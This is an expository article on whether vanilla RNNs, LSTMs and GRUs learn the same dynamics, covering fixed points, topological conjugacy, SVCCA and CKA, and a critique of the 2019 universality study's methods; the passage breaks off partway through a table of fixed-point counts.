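# Do different recurrent networks learn the same solution? Shared and individual dynamics in vanilla RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs

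## Recurrent networks, fixed points, and what it means for two networks to work alike

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used these networks for speech recognition and translation. Neuroscientists train them on laboratory tasks, such as holding a cue in memory or adding up noisy evidence, to compare the networks' activity with recordings from a brain. Sussillo and Barak (2012) pointed out in *Opening the Black Box* that training specifies what a network should output but not how it should compute it, and that most users treated the trained network as a black box.

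Recurrent networks come in several architectures, which differ in the rule that computes the new hidden state from the old one. Researchers can train different architectures on one task until all perform equally well, and then ask whether they have learned the same solution. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) did this with thousands of networks in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They reported that the shape of the activity varied considerably with the architecture, while the arrangement of fixed points (states at which a network comes to rest) "often appears universal". Whether these findings conflict depends on what "the same solution" means, and dynamical systems theory offers more than one definition. A network with a single unit is enough to show how the definitions differ.

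### The update rules

Write $h_t$ for the hidden state at time step $t$ and $x_t$ for the input. A recurrent network is then an update rule together with a linear readout, which turns the hidden state into the output $z_t$:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad z_t = W^{z} h_t + b^{z}$$

Whatever the network retains of earlier inputs has to pass through $h$. The architectures differ only in $F$. The simplest, the vanilla RNN, takes a weighted sum of the old state and the input and applies an activation function $s$ to each unit:

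$$h_t = s(W^{h} h_{t-1} + W^{x} x_t + b)$$

Here $s$ is usually tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0.

Gated architectures add vectors of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other vectors unit by unit. A logistic sigmoid, $\sigma$, keeps them in that range. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has two such gates:

$$r_t = \sigma(W^{rh} h_{t-1} + W^{rx} x_t + b^{r})$$
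$$u_t = \sigma(W^{uh} h_{t-1} + W^{ux} x_t + b^{u})$$
$$c_t = s(W^{ch}(r_t \cdot h_{t-1}) + W^{cx} x_t + b^{c})$$
$$h_t = u_t \cdot h_{t-1} + (1-u_t)\cdot c_t$$

The update gate $u_t$ sets what fraction of each unit's old value carries over, and the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate new state $c_t$.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate memory vector $c_t$ beside $h_t$ and has three gates, $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$. Each is a sigmoid of its own weighted sum of $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, exactly as in the GRU:

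$$c^{in}_t = s(W^{ch} h_{t-1} + W^{cx} x_t + b^{c})$$
$$c_t = f_t \cdot c_{t-1} + i_t \cdot c^{in}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \cdot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old memory, the input gate $i_t$ scales what the new candidate adds to it, and the output gate $o_t$ scales how much of the memory passes into $h_t$. Since an LSTM carries both the memory and $h_t$ forward, the state that goes into $F$ is the two vectors stacked together, which is how Maheswaranathan and colleagues treat it.

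The update-gate RNN (UGRNN) is a vanilla RNN with one gate, or equivalently a GRU without the reset gate. Its hidden state is $h_t = g_t \cdot h_{t-1} + (1-g_t)\cdot c_t$, where $g_t$ is the gate and $c_t$ is the vanilla RNN update. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) introduced it as a minimal gated network in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, after earlier work had found that removing the forget gate particularly hurt the LSTM's performance.

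In the same paper, Collins and colleagues tuned each architecture, often with hundreds to thousands of training runs per setting, and measured how much it could store. All of them stored roughly 3 to 6 bits about the task per parameter, and about one real number of input history per unit. The vanilla RNN had slightly more capacity than the gated networks but was far harder to train. So we should expect these architectures to score equally on a task after careful training, and equal scores give almost no evidence of whether the networks work alike inside.

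### A network that stores one bit

Take a vanilla RNN with one tanh unit, a recurrent weight of 2, an input weight of 1 and no bias. While there is no input, its update rule is

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$$

A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update rule maps to itself while the input stays constant, so $h^* = F(h^*, x^*)$. This network has three fixed points, at 0, near +0.96 and near −0.96. It stays at 0 if it starts there. If it starts at 0.01, it moves through 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.31, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.92 and settles near 0.96. Starting at −0.01 produces the same values with negative signs. The network therefore keeps the sign of its starting state for as long as it runs, which makes it a one-bit memory. A readout weight of about 1.04 converts the stored value to +1 or −1.

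A strong enough input changes the stored bit. Suppose the state is +0.96 and a single pulse of −3 arrives. The state jumps to −0.80, then moves through −0.92 and −0.95 towards the other resting value. A pulse of −1 is too weak to flip the bit. The state drops to 0.72, then climbs back through 0.90 to +0.96. The same happens with any single pulse weaker than about −1.9: the state recovers and the bit does not flip.

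What separates the memories at ±0.96 from the fixed point at 0 is stability, and one can read stability off the linearized dynamics. Near a fixed point,

$$h_t \approx h^* + J\,(h_{t-1} - h^*), \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

where $J$, the Jacobian matrix, collects the slopes of every unit's new value with respect to every unit's old value. Each eigenvalue of $J$ belongs to a direction (or, if complex, to a plane in which the state rotates), and its magnitude is the factor by which a small displacement in that direction grows or shrinks at each step. Below 1, the displacement dies out. Above 1, it grows. A fixed point with all its eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude is stable, an attractor. With one unit the Jacobian is a single slope, $2(1-h^{*2})$, which comes to about 0.17 at the two memories and 2 at the origin. An error of 0.01 at a memory is down to 0.0017 one step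 later, while at the origin it doubles.

With more units, a fixed point can be stable in some directions and unstable in others, making it a saddle. Two unconnected copies of the one-bit unit together have nine fixed points. Four are attractors, one for each setting of two bits. The point with both units at 0 is unstable in every direction. The other four are saddles, with one unit at 0, the other at ±0.96, and eigenvalues 2 and 0.17. Each lies between two attractors that differ in one bit. Sussillo and Barak considered saddles of this kind especially informative because states from a large region drift in along the stable directions and then leave along the unstable one, toward one attractor or the other.

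Some tasks need something other than isolated fixed points. If the rule is $h_t = h_{t-1}$, every state is a fixed point with slope 1, so the unit can hold any value. A line attractor is a line of such fixed points in a larger network. It has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line and eigenvalues below 1 across it, so the network keeps its position along the line and returns to the line when pushed off it. A slow manifold is a looser version, a curve or surface that attracts nearby states and along which the state moves slowly. A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the network goes around repeatedly. Changing the recurrent weight from 2 to −2 gives the crudest version, in which the unit alternates between +0.96 and −0.96 forever.

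A network can hold a memory for the length of a task without an exact fixed point. If the input of the one-bit network is held at −0.54, no state near its upper memory solves the fixed-point equation any more. But around $h = 0.71$ the state moves by only 0.004 per step and takes dozens of steps to drift past on its way down, so it would serve as a memory in a task that lasts ten steps. Sussillo and Barak call such states slow points and showed that linearization can still be valid around them, provided that the leftover drift and the curvature are both small next to the linear term. Maheswaranathan and colleagues count slow points as fixed points, as does most of the later literature. This is reasonable, though it means that whether a point counts as fixed always depends on the length of the task. It also matters for line attractors, which trained networks seem to reach only approximately.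 Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite a conjecture by Jordan, Sokol and Park that even GRUs cannot produce the infinitely many fixed points of a true line attractor.

To find these points in a network with hundreds of units, researchers numerically minimise the squared distance between $h$ and $F(h, x^*)$, starting from many states that the network visits while it performs the task. This finds both attractors and saddles, whereas running the network forward would miss the saddles. Where the minimisation stops at a small value above zero, the state is a candidate slow point. The method is not guaranteed to find every point. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) explains that one can in principle solve for the fixed points of a ReLU network exactly, since the dynamics are linear within each pattern of active and inactive units, but $N$ units have $2^N$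 such patterns.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem is the usual justification for relying on the linear approximation: close to a fixed point with no eigenvalue of magnitude exactly 1, the nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization. A line attractor, which a network uses to store a continuous quantity, has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem does not apply to it. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap and adds that it has caused little trouble in practice.

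### Relabelling the states

Now rename every state of the one-bit network by its cube, $y = h^3$. Nothing about the mechanism has changed, only the number written on each state, and the update rule in the new labels is

$$y_t = \left[\tanh\!\left(2\,y_{t-1}^{1/3}\right)\right]^3$$

This network also has three fixed points, an unstable one at 0 and stable ones near ±0.88. Every run of the old network corresponds to a run of the new one, step for step.

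Mathematicians call two such systems topologically conjugate. The definition requires a map $\varphi$ from the states of one system to the states of the other that is one-to-one, covers every state, and is continuous in both directions (a homeomorphism), and that satisfies

$$\varphi(F(h)) = G(\varphi(h)) \quad \text{for every state } h$$

In words, updating and then relabelling gives the same state as relabelling and then updating. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) presents conjugacy as the formal version of "same computation", since the transition rule is what remains after any relabelling. The relabelling must be continuous because stability depends on how neighbouring states behave, and a relabelling that scattered neighbours would destroy it. *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* (2021) notes that, with continuity, the periodic orbits of the two systems correspond one to one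 and keep their stability. This includes fixed points, which are the simplest periodic orbits.

A comparison of the two networks by their activity comes out less favourably. The standard geometric measures ask how well one set of hidden states matches another after the best linear alignment (singular vector canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA, is the one that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used). With a single unit this reduces to the ordinary correlation between $h$ and $y$. If $h$ is spread evenly over the range from −1 to 1, the correlation is

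$$\frac{1/5}{\sqrt{1/3 \times 1/7}} \approx 0.92$$

The measure shows a difference between two networks that were constructed to have the same mechanism, with only their states labelled differently. Stretching or shifting the states cannot remove this difference, because the two labellings are related by a cube, not a straight line. The correlation also depends on which states are included. If the network spends nearly all its time close to the two memories, the correlation rises to almost 1, since a straight line can always match two points. In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues list such differences in sampling among the reasons why geometric measures can report a mismatch between systems with equivalent dynamics.

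The linearized dynamics also change, but only at 0, where the slope goes from 2 to 8 because a small displacement that doubles in $h$ grows by a factor of $2^3$ in $h^3$. At the outer fixed points the slope is still 0.17. *Theory IIIb* (2018), a paper on generalization in deep networks, describes the levels of conjugacy that explain this. If the relabelling is linear, the Jacobians of two linear systems must be similar matrices, with the same eigenvalues. A smooth relabelling with a smooth inverse also preserves the eigenvalues at each fixed point. If the relabelling is only continuous, linearized systems in continuous time need only have the same number of stable and unstable directions. The cube is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has an infinite slope at 0, so the eigenvalue can change only at that point.

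### Geometry, linearization and topology

A gate is a more realistic way to alter a network than a cube. Adding a gate to the one-bit unit, as in a UGRNN, and fixing its value at 0.8 gives $h_t = 0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.2\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. A state $h$ is a fixed point of this rule exactly when $h = \tanh(2h)$, which is also the condition without the gate, so the fixed points stay where they were. The gate does change the slopes, to 0.83 at the memories and 1.2 at the origin, so the unit returns to a memory more slowly after a disturbance than the ungated unit does.

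| Network | Fixed points | Slope at the memories | Slope at 0 | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit unit, $h$ | 0, ±0.96 | 0.17 | 2 | two attractors, one unstable point between |
| Relabelled, $y = h^3$ | 0, ±0.88 | 0.17 | 8 | the same |
| With a gate at 0.8 | 0, ±0.96 | 0.83 | 1.2 | the same |

The gated and ungated units are also topologically conjugate between the two memories, because both rules are continuous and increasing, have the same three fixed points, and move states in the same direction between those points. But the units take different amounts of time to recover from noise, so an engineer who cares about recovery time would hardly call them equivalent.

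Representational geometry describes where the hidden states lie relative to one another, up to a linear alignment. Linearized dynamics describe how quickly, and along how many directions, small displacements grow or fade near each fixed point. Fixed-point topology includes only the number of fixed points, the stability of each, and which of them lead to which, and can be drawn as a graph with the fixed points as nodes. Two networks can share a topology and still differ greatly in geometry and linearized dynamics, as the table shows. Sharing a topology is also a weaker condition than conjugacy, because two networks with matching fixed points are not conjugate if only one of them has a limit cycle.

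Researchers nonetheless compare fixed points rather than test for conjugacy, because they can find and count fixed points. Testing for conjugacy would require finding the relabelling $\varphi$, which nobody knows in advance for two trained networks. As Godara and colleagues note, that search would have to cover an infinite-dimensional space of candidate maps.

### Identical paths, different responses

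The relabelled network shows that one mechanism can have two geometries. Different mechanisms can also produce the same trajectory. If the one-bit unit stays at its upper memory for a whole trial, and a second unit that only copies its own previous state, $h_t = h_{t-1}$, starts at the same value, their recorded activity is identical. But if we then push both down to 0.5, the one-bit unit recovers through 0.76 and 0.91 to 0.96, while the copying unit stays at 0.5.

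Comparing slopes would have distinguished that pair (0.17 against 1), but it would not distinguish every pair. For example, we could replace the copying unit with a linear unit that uses the one-bit unit's linearization at its upper memory for every state. The two units would then have the same path and slope, and they would respond almost identically to small pushes. But if both were pushed to −0.5, the one-bit unit would settle into its lower memory, while the linear unit would return to +0.96, its only fixed point.

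Ostrow and colleagues built a larger-scale version of this situation. They took three noisy recurrent networks that Galgali and colleagues had described as rival strategies for a perceptual decision: one with a pair of attractors, one with a line attractor, and one with a single stable point at which accumulated evidence leaks away. They then optimised the inputs to the line-attractor and single-point networks until their trial-averaged trajectories were indistinguishable from those of the network with two attractors. A method that uses only average trajectories therefore cannot tell the three apart. The noise makes it possible to distinguish them because each network responds differently to random perturbations. The line attractor preserves a perturbation along its length, the single stable point makes it decay, and the pair of attractors amplifies it near the boundary between them. Ostrow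 and colleagues therefore worked from single noisy trajectories. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* also uses this information, by comparing fluctuations around the mean trajectories as well as the means.

Artificial networks allow a more direct approach, because anyone who has the weights can run the update rule from any state, including states that no trial reaches. This is often impossible with recordings from an animal, so the experimenter has to rely on the brain's own noise.

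## How the 2019 study trained and compared thousands of networks

The slides for the study's conference talk, *Universality and Individuality in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), list the advantages of training artificial networks on the same tasks as laboratory animals. The networks are easy to probe and dissect, and researchers can run a huge number of experiments on a computer. By 2019 several groups had reported that trained networks and real neurons showed similar activity. Maheswaranathan and colleagues considered these matches hard to interpret because artificial networks have very little in common with brains physically, and because infinitely many networks are consistent with any one task or recording.

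To interpret a match between a trained network and neural recordings, one has to know how much the property being compared varies from one architecture to another. Suppose that a trained GRU matches a monkey's recordings with a score of 0.8. If a vanilla RNN trained on the same task reached only 0.5, that would be some evidence that the monkey's circuit works more like a GRU. If every architecture reached 0.8, we should expect the same score from anything that solves the task, and the match would be almost no evidence about how the circuit works. The question also mattered in practice, because computational neuroscientists had mostly used vanilla RNNs but were starting to adopt LSTMs and GRUs, the gated networks that machine learning engineers preferred, for more complex tasks. Nobody knew whether the neuroscientists' conclusions would still hold in the gated networks.

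### The analogy with phase transitions

The word "universality" comes from physics. As water under pressure approaches its critical point, the difference in density between liquid and vapour shrinks to zero. A magnet similarly loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. Close to the critical temperature $T_c$, both quantities shrink as $(T_c - T)^{\beta}$, and the exponent $\beta$ is about 0.33 for both water and certain magnets. Physicists place these materials in the same universality class, along with the Ising model, a grid of arrows that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They can therefore study the exponent in this simple model and apply the answer to water.

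Maheswaranathan and colleagues hoped for something similar with recurrent networks. If some properties of the dynamics are constant within a class of networks, a theorist could work them out for the simplest member, and the result would hold for the complicated members and perhaps for a brain circuit. Physicists have a theory that explains why water and magnets share an exponent, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledge that such theory is largely lacking for recurrent networks. They therefore trained a large population of networks and looked for what stayed the same.

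### The networks and the tasks

They varied four things: the architecture (vanilla RNN, UGRNN, GRU or LSTM), the activation function (tanh or ReLU, with the gates always sigmoid), the number of units (64, 128 or 256) and the strength of L2 regularization. L2 regularization is a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and its coefficient took the values $10^{-5}$, $10^{-4}$, $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. That makes $4 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 = 96$ configurations. They trained each one from 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks for each of three tasks:

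- **Three-bit memory:** three input channels each deliver an occasional pulse of +1 or −1, with a 5% chance at each of 100 time steps, and the network has to report the last pulse on every channel.
- **Sine wave generation:** a constant input between 0 and 1 sets a frequency between 1 and 5 Hz, and the network has to produce a sine wave of that frequency for five simulated seconds, or 500 steps.
- **Context-dependent integration:** two noisy input streams run for 30 steps, and the network has to report the running sum of whichever stream a context signal selects.

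LSTMs with ReLU did not train effectively on the sine wave task, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded them from it. This removed 12 configurations, or 360 networks.

A badly tuned network might look unusual only because it learned badly. This was a particular risk for the vanilla RNN, which Collins and colleagues had found far harder to train than the gated networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore ran a separate random search for every configuration, over the initial learning rate, its decay rate, the momentum and the threshold for clipping large gradients. They kept the settings that did best on held-out validation data. They trained every network for 20,000 iterations on batches of 64 trials, and all the networks reached low error.

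Because each configuration was carefully tuned, the 96 configurations differ in their training settings as well as in the four things the design varies on purpose. If tuning generally gave GRUs a higher learning rate than vanilla RNNs, the learning rate could explain some of the difference between the two groups. This hardly matters to a neuroscientist who would tune each network anyway, but it does matter for the claim that the update rule itself causes the difference.

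A reviewer of Maheswaranathan and colleagues' study pointed out that the vanilla RNN is a special case of the gated networks. For example, a UGRNN whose gate stays at 0 is a vanilla RNN. A gated network could therefore in principle use any solution that a vanilla RNN can. Differences between the architectures would then reflect which solutions training reaches most easily from the usual starting weights, rather than what each architecture can compute.

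### Two measures of geometry

To compare the representational geometry of two networks, researchers give both the same test inputs and record each network's hidden states in a matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The networks can have different numbers of units because only the rows have to correspond.

SVCCA, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) introduced for comparing layers of deep networks, starts by finding each network's principal components separately. These are patterns of joint activity ranked by how much of the variance they carry. The 2019 study kept the top components that together hold about 95% of the variance and dropped the rest as noise. (Raghu and colleagues kept 99%.) SVCCA then finds a weighted sum of the first network's components and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. Their correlation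 is $\rho_1$. Repeating the search with new sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones gives $\rho_2$, and so on until the components run out. The similarity is the average of these correlations, and the distance is one minus the average. For example, correlations of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 give a similarity of 0.75 and a distance of 0.25.

Because the weighted sums can stretch or shrink any component, a component that carries 60% of the variance counts no more than one that carries 6%. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected to this. They observed that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components, so a measure that ignores size discards real information. Their alternative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), first asks how similar each network's responses are to every pair of inputs,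 and then compares the two tables of similarities. In its linear form it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \,\lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the two matrices of hidden states after subtracting each unit's mean, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues showed that this amounts to a canonical correlation analysis in which each component counts in proportion to the variance it carries. Rotating a network's states, or scaling all of them by one factor, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching them in one direction does not.

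SVCCA and CKA can disagree widely. Suppose two networks have the same two components, with variances 9 and 1 in network A but 1 and 9 in network B. SVCCA gives a perfect similarity of 1, because rescaling the components makes the networks identical, while CKA gives $(9 \times 1 + 1 \times 9)/82$, or about 0.22. Now suppose the networks share only one component, which has variance 9 in both, and each also has a component of variance 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so SVCCA gives 0.5, but CKA gives $81/82$, or about 0.99.

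Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed both SVCCA and linear CKA, and both measures grouped the trained networks by architecture and by activation function, so SVCCA's insensitivity to variance cannot explain the grouping. Both measures are linear, however, and another reviewer asked whether the authors had tried a nonlinear one. Linearity matters for pairs such as the one-bit network and its relabelling by the cube, which share a mechanism but have an SVCCA distance of 0.08. Linear CKA, which for single units is the squared correlation, gives them a similarity of 0.84.

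Researchers still rely on these measures. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as one of the most widely used ways to compare networks across architectures. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) treats it as a score for how well a model predicts neural data, the kind of use that worried Maheswaranathan and colleagues. Some users have heeded the warning. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) cites their study for the point that CKA can be overly sensitive to architecture, and compares layers of different types only by how their similarity varies.

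### Turning fixed points into a graph

Maheswaranathan and colleagues based the other half of the comparison on fixed-point topology. While searching for fixed points, they held constant the inputs that define a trial's condition, such as the command frequency or the context signal, and set inputs that vary over time, such as memory pulses and noise, to 0.

On the memory task they then built a graph with a node for each fixed point. They started the network a small distance from a fixed point, let it run, and noted which fixed point it went to. They did this 100 times for each point, and the fraction of runs that ended at a given destination became the weight of the edge to it. For the one-bit network of the previous section, with its fixed points in the order −0.96, 0 and +0.96, the expected table of weights is

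$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of the table is a starting point and each column a destination. Runs that start at either of the two memories stay there. Of the runs that start at the unstable point in the middle, about half end at each memory. The gated version of the unit and the version relabelled by the cube have the same expected table, so by this measure all three are the same network.

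The distance between two networks is the Euclidean distance between their tables, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between matching entries. Because each point gets only 100 runs, some of this distance is due to chance. For example, if the runs from the middle point split 47 to 53 in one network and 55 to 45 in an identical one, that difference alone puts the two about 0.11 apart.

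Subtraction requires knowing which fixed point in one network corresponds to which in the other. Matching two graphs node by node is hard in general, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues instead sorted the fixed points by their readout values, comparing the first output channel, then the second where the first is equal, and so on. The state that stores −1 on every channel therefore has the same place in every table. This shortcut is sensible because it matches the points by what they mean for the task, but it requires treating nearly equal readouts as equal. Otherwise, a difference of 0.01 on the first channel could reorder the whole table.

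For the integration task, the 2019 study used a different graph, whose edges join fixed points that are nearest neighbours in the space of hidden states. This graph depends on distances, so it is not purely topological. For example, if three fixed points lie at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the nearest neighbour of the middle one is the point above it. Cubing the coordinates moves the points to about 0.01, 0.22 and 0.73, and the nearest neighbour of the middle one becomes the point below it, although the mechanism is unchanged. Because the graphs differ between tasks, "fixed-point topology" refers to somewhat different measurements on each.

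### From distances to pictures

Each measure yields a table of the distances between all pairs of networks. To visualise these tables, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used multidimensional scaling (MDS), which places each network as a dot on a plane so that the distances between dots match those in the table as closely as possible. A plane can't always preserve every distance. For example, four networks that are all equally far apart would form a tetrahedron, which can't be flattened without distorting some distances. The researchers coloured each dot by architecture or activation function. If the colours form separate clusters, the measured property depends on the architecture or activation function, and if they mix, it seems not to.

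These plots are the main evidence for the contrast between geometry and topology. One reviewer of the paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues complained that the results appeared "only visually using MDS". The reviewer found this convincing in most cases but qualitative, and asked for a number to summarise the results. The reviewer also called MDS "very weak support" for one of the claims, but raised the paper's score to 8 after the authors replied.

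An SVCCA distance is one minus a correlation, and a graph distance is a sum over differences in probability, so the two have no common unit. A tighter cluster of dots in the plot of graph distances therefore doesn't by itself show that topology varies less than geometry. The average distance between networks of different architectures, divided by the average distance between networks of the same architecture, would have been comparable across measures and could have been calculated from the study's existing data.

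The summary plots also leave out 36 of the 96 configurations, all of them gated networks with ReLU. Plots coloured by architecture include only tanh networks, and those coloured by activation function include only vanilla RNNs. The appendix has full distance matrices for SVCCA and CKA, but not for the fixed-point graphs.

### The networks that were left out

Two tables can be subtracted only if they are the same size, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded every network whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. This removed less than 10% of the networks. They describe the need for equal numbers of fixed points as the one major limitation of the fixed-point analysis.

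The number of fixed points is itself part of the topology. A test of universality should count a network with an extra attractor as an exception, but the rule discards it before the comparison. This does not overturn the main finding, because more than 90% of the networks did agree on the number, but it could hide an exception confined to one type of network. Each pairing of an architecture with an activation function accounts for 360 of the 2,880 networks on a task, and 10% of the total is 288. So the rule could have removed nearly four fifths of the ReLU GRUs, for example, while discarding less than 10% of all networks. Without a breakdown of the discarded networks by architecture, readers can't tell whether this happened.

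Some of the discarded networks may have been typical ones in which the numerical search missed a fixed point. The count is even less meaningful on a line attractor, because slow points lie all along the line and the number the search returns depends partly on its settings. A network with an unusual count may also perform the usual computation. In *DFORM*, Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2024) criticised comparisons that amount to visual inspection or counting fixed points, and proposed a method that works when the counts differ. They train an invertible neural network to map the states of one system onto those of the other, then measure how closely the directions of movement agree after the mapping. A score of 1 means that the trajectories of one system map onto those of the other, possibly at different speeds.

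Chen and colleagues applied this method to models trained on a standard neuroscience task and found functionally similar dynamics despite overt differences in the models' attractors. However, on pairs of systems they had constructed to be equivalent, the method scored above 0.99 for only 22 of 30 oscillators and 26 of 30 systems with two attractors and a saddle. A lower score may therefore reflect a failed search for a mapping rather than a difference between the systems.

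Maheswaranathan and colleagues use the phrase "often appears universal" in their abstract but write only of "hints of universality" in their discussion, and the second wording fits the evidence better. Most of the trained networks had the same number of fixed points, and the plots mostly show no clustering of the networks' graphs by architecture, but the researchers did not quantify the agreement and excluded the clearest candidates for disagreement. The evidence also comes from three simple tasks. One reviewer suspected that each task allows only one solution strategy, which would make matching fixed points nearly trivial, and asked whether different tasks could break the pattern.

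## Three-bit memory and sine waves: different geometry, matching fixed points

In response to the reviews, Maheswaranathan and colleagues offered to say more about why they chose these tasks and which basic computations each one exposes. That does not address the suspicion that each task allows only one strategy. Testing this suspicion requires working out what a network needs to perform each task and comparing that with what the trained networks have.

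### Three independent bits have 27 fixed points

In the flip-flop task each channel receives a pulse every 20 steps on average, and about half of the pulses only repeat the value already in memory. A network could store the three bits in three unconnected copies of the one-bit unit from the first section, one for each channel. Only the input weight has to change, from 1 to 3, because at a weight of 1 a pulse is too weak to flip the bit.

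Each unit can rest at −0.96, 0 or +0.96, so the three together have $3^3 = 27$ fixed points. A unit at 0 contributes one unstable direction, and a unit at ±0.96 contributes none. To count the fixed points with $k$ unstable directions, choose which $k$ units are at 0, then choose a sign for each of the others:

$$\binom{3}{k}\, 2^{3-k} = 8,\ 12,\ 6,\ 1 \qquad \text{for } k = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

The 27 points form a cube. The 8 stable points are at the corners, the 12 saddles with one unstable direction are at the midpoints of the edges, the 6 with two unstable directions are at the centres of the faces, and the point that is unstable in all three directions is at the centre of the cube.

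Flipping one bit moves the state along an edge, and once the state passes the saddle halfway along, it continues to the next memory. Sussillo and Barak demonstrated this in a trained network of 1,000 units by increasing the height of a pulse in small steps from 0 to its normal value of 1. The state passed closer to a saddle with each step until the pulse was strong enough to carry it over to the next memory.

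The bits in a trained network are unlikely to be fully independent. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) worked out how much two bits can interact before the pattern breaks. They took two tanh units, each with a recurrent weight of 3, and connected each to the other with a weight of $3b$. As $b$ increases from 0, the two memories in which the bits disagree become easier to leave, but all four memories survive until $b$ reaches about 0.47, when those two disappear. The ideal pattern can therefore survive quite a lot of cross-talk. Extra units need not break it either. Units that only follow the first three add stable directions but no fixed points, so a network of 64 or 256 units could have the same 27 fixed points.

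### The fixed points of trained networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe a representative network that matches this pattern. It has eight stable fixed points, one for each setting of the bits, and saddles with one, two and three unstable directions that route the state to the right memory. They do not report how many saddles of each kind it has.

Other researchers have found the same eight attractors. *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs* (2023) reports them for every network whose validation error fell below 0.01. Besides vanilla RNNs, the comparison included neural ODEs, in which a small deep network computes how fast the state changes. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* (2020) shows four networks trained on the task, each with its cube of attractors rotated in a different direction.

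SVCCA distances do not change when the cube is rotated in this way or stretched into a slanted box. Yet the distances Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured grouped the tanh networks by architecture and the vanilla RNNs by activation function. The differences must therefore lie in something else, such as the paths between the corners or corners that do not form even a slanted box.

A reviewer asked whether a gated network would move away from a vanilla RNN's solution if training started close to it. The authors suspected that its weights would not change, since the vanilla RNN already solves these tasks well. If so, the vanilla geometry would have worked just as well for the gated networks. But the L2 penalty gives some reason to doubt their guess, because a gate that is almost shut needs a large negative bias or large weights, which the penalty would tend to shrink.

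The plot of fixed-point graphs showed little of the grouping that SVCCA found. This is decent evidence against large differences in how the saddles route the state, but weak evidence against small ones. In the ideal network, runs that start near an edge saddle end at two memories equally often, those from a face saddle at four, and those from the centre at eight. With 100 runs per fixed point, chance alone would put two identical networks about 0.48 apart. If the runs from one face saddle in one of the networks split 40, 40, 10 and 10 instead of evenly, the distance would rise only to about 0.56, which would be hard to see in a plot. If all six face saddles differed in this way, the distance would be about 0.87.

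Sussillo and Barak had earlier found a network less like the ideal one. Their search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were the memories and two had four unstable directions each, which leaves 16 saddles with one unstable direction. The ideal network has 12 such saddles, one per edge of the cube, but in their network some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. The two points with four unstable directions seemed to connect three memories each, "with no obvious utility".

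It is a coincidence that 26 is so close to 27, and the list of 26 fixed points cannot be complete. The network has no bias terms, so when there is no input, the state with every unit at 0 is a fixed point. Reversing every sign in a nonzero fixed point gives another fixed point, so these come in pairs, and adding the one at 0 makes the total odd.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that the search missed at least seven fixed points. In a continuous-time network with bounded activity, like this one, fixed points with an even number of unstable directions outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one, provided that no fixed point is exactly on the border of stability. The ideal cube satisfies this, with $8 + 6 = 14$ even points and $12 + 1 = 13$ odd ones. The search found 16 odd points, which require at least 17 even ones, but it found only $8 + 2 = 10$. The missing points probably lie far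 from the states that the network visits, where they would hardly affect its performance, but they would affect any comparison that requires two networks to have the same number of fixed points.

The training method may also explain some of the difference. Sussillo and Barak trained this network with FORCE, which here changed only the output weights. The output feeds back into the network, so changing these weights changes the dynamics, but most of the recurrent connectivity stays random. The 2019 networks learned by gradient descent, so the match between their fixed points was found across architectures but with only one training method.

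### Does the flip-flop task leave a choice?

The number of saddles could have been very different. Ceni and colleagues also designed a network with two units per bit, which let them tune how strong a pulse has to be to flip a bit. Each pair has five fixed points: two attractors, two saddles and one point that is unstable in both directions. A two-bit memory made from two pairs has $5^2 = 25$ fixed points, compared with 9 for two single units. A three-bit memory would have $5^3 = 125$.

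| Three-bit network | Stable | 1 unstable direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per bit | 8 | 12 | 6 | 1 | – | – | – | 27 |
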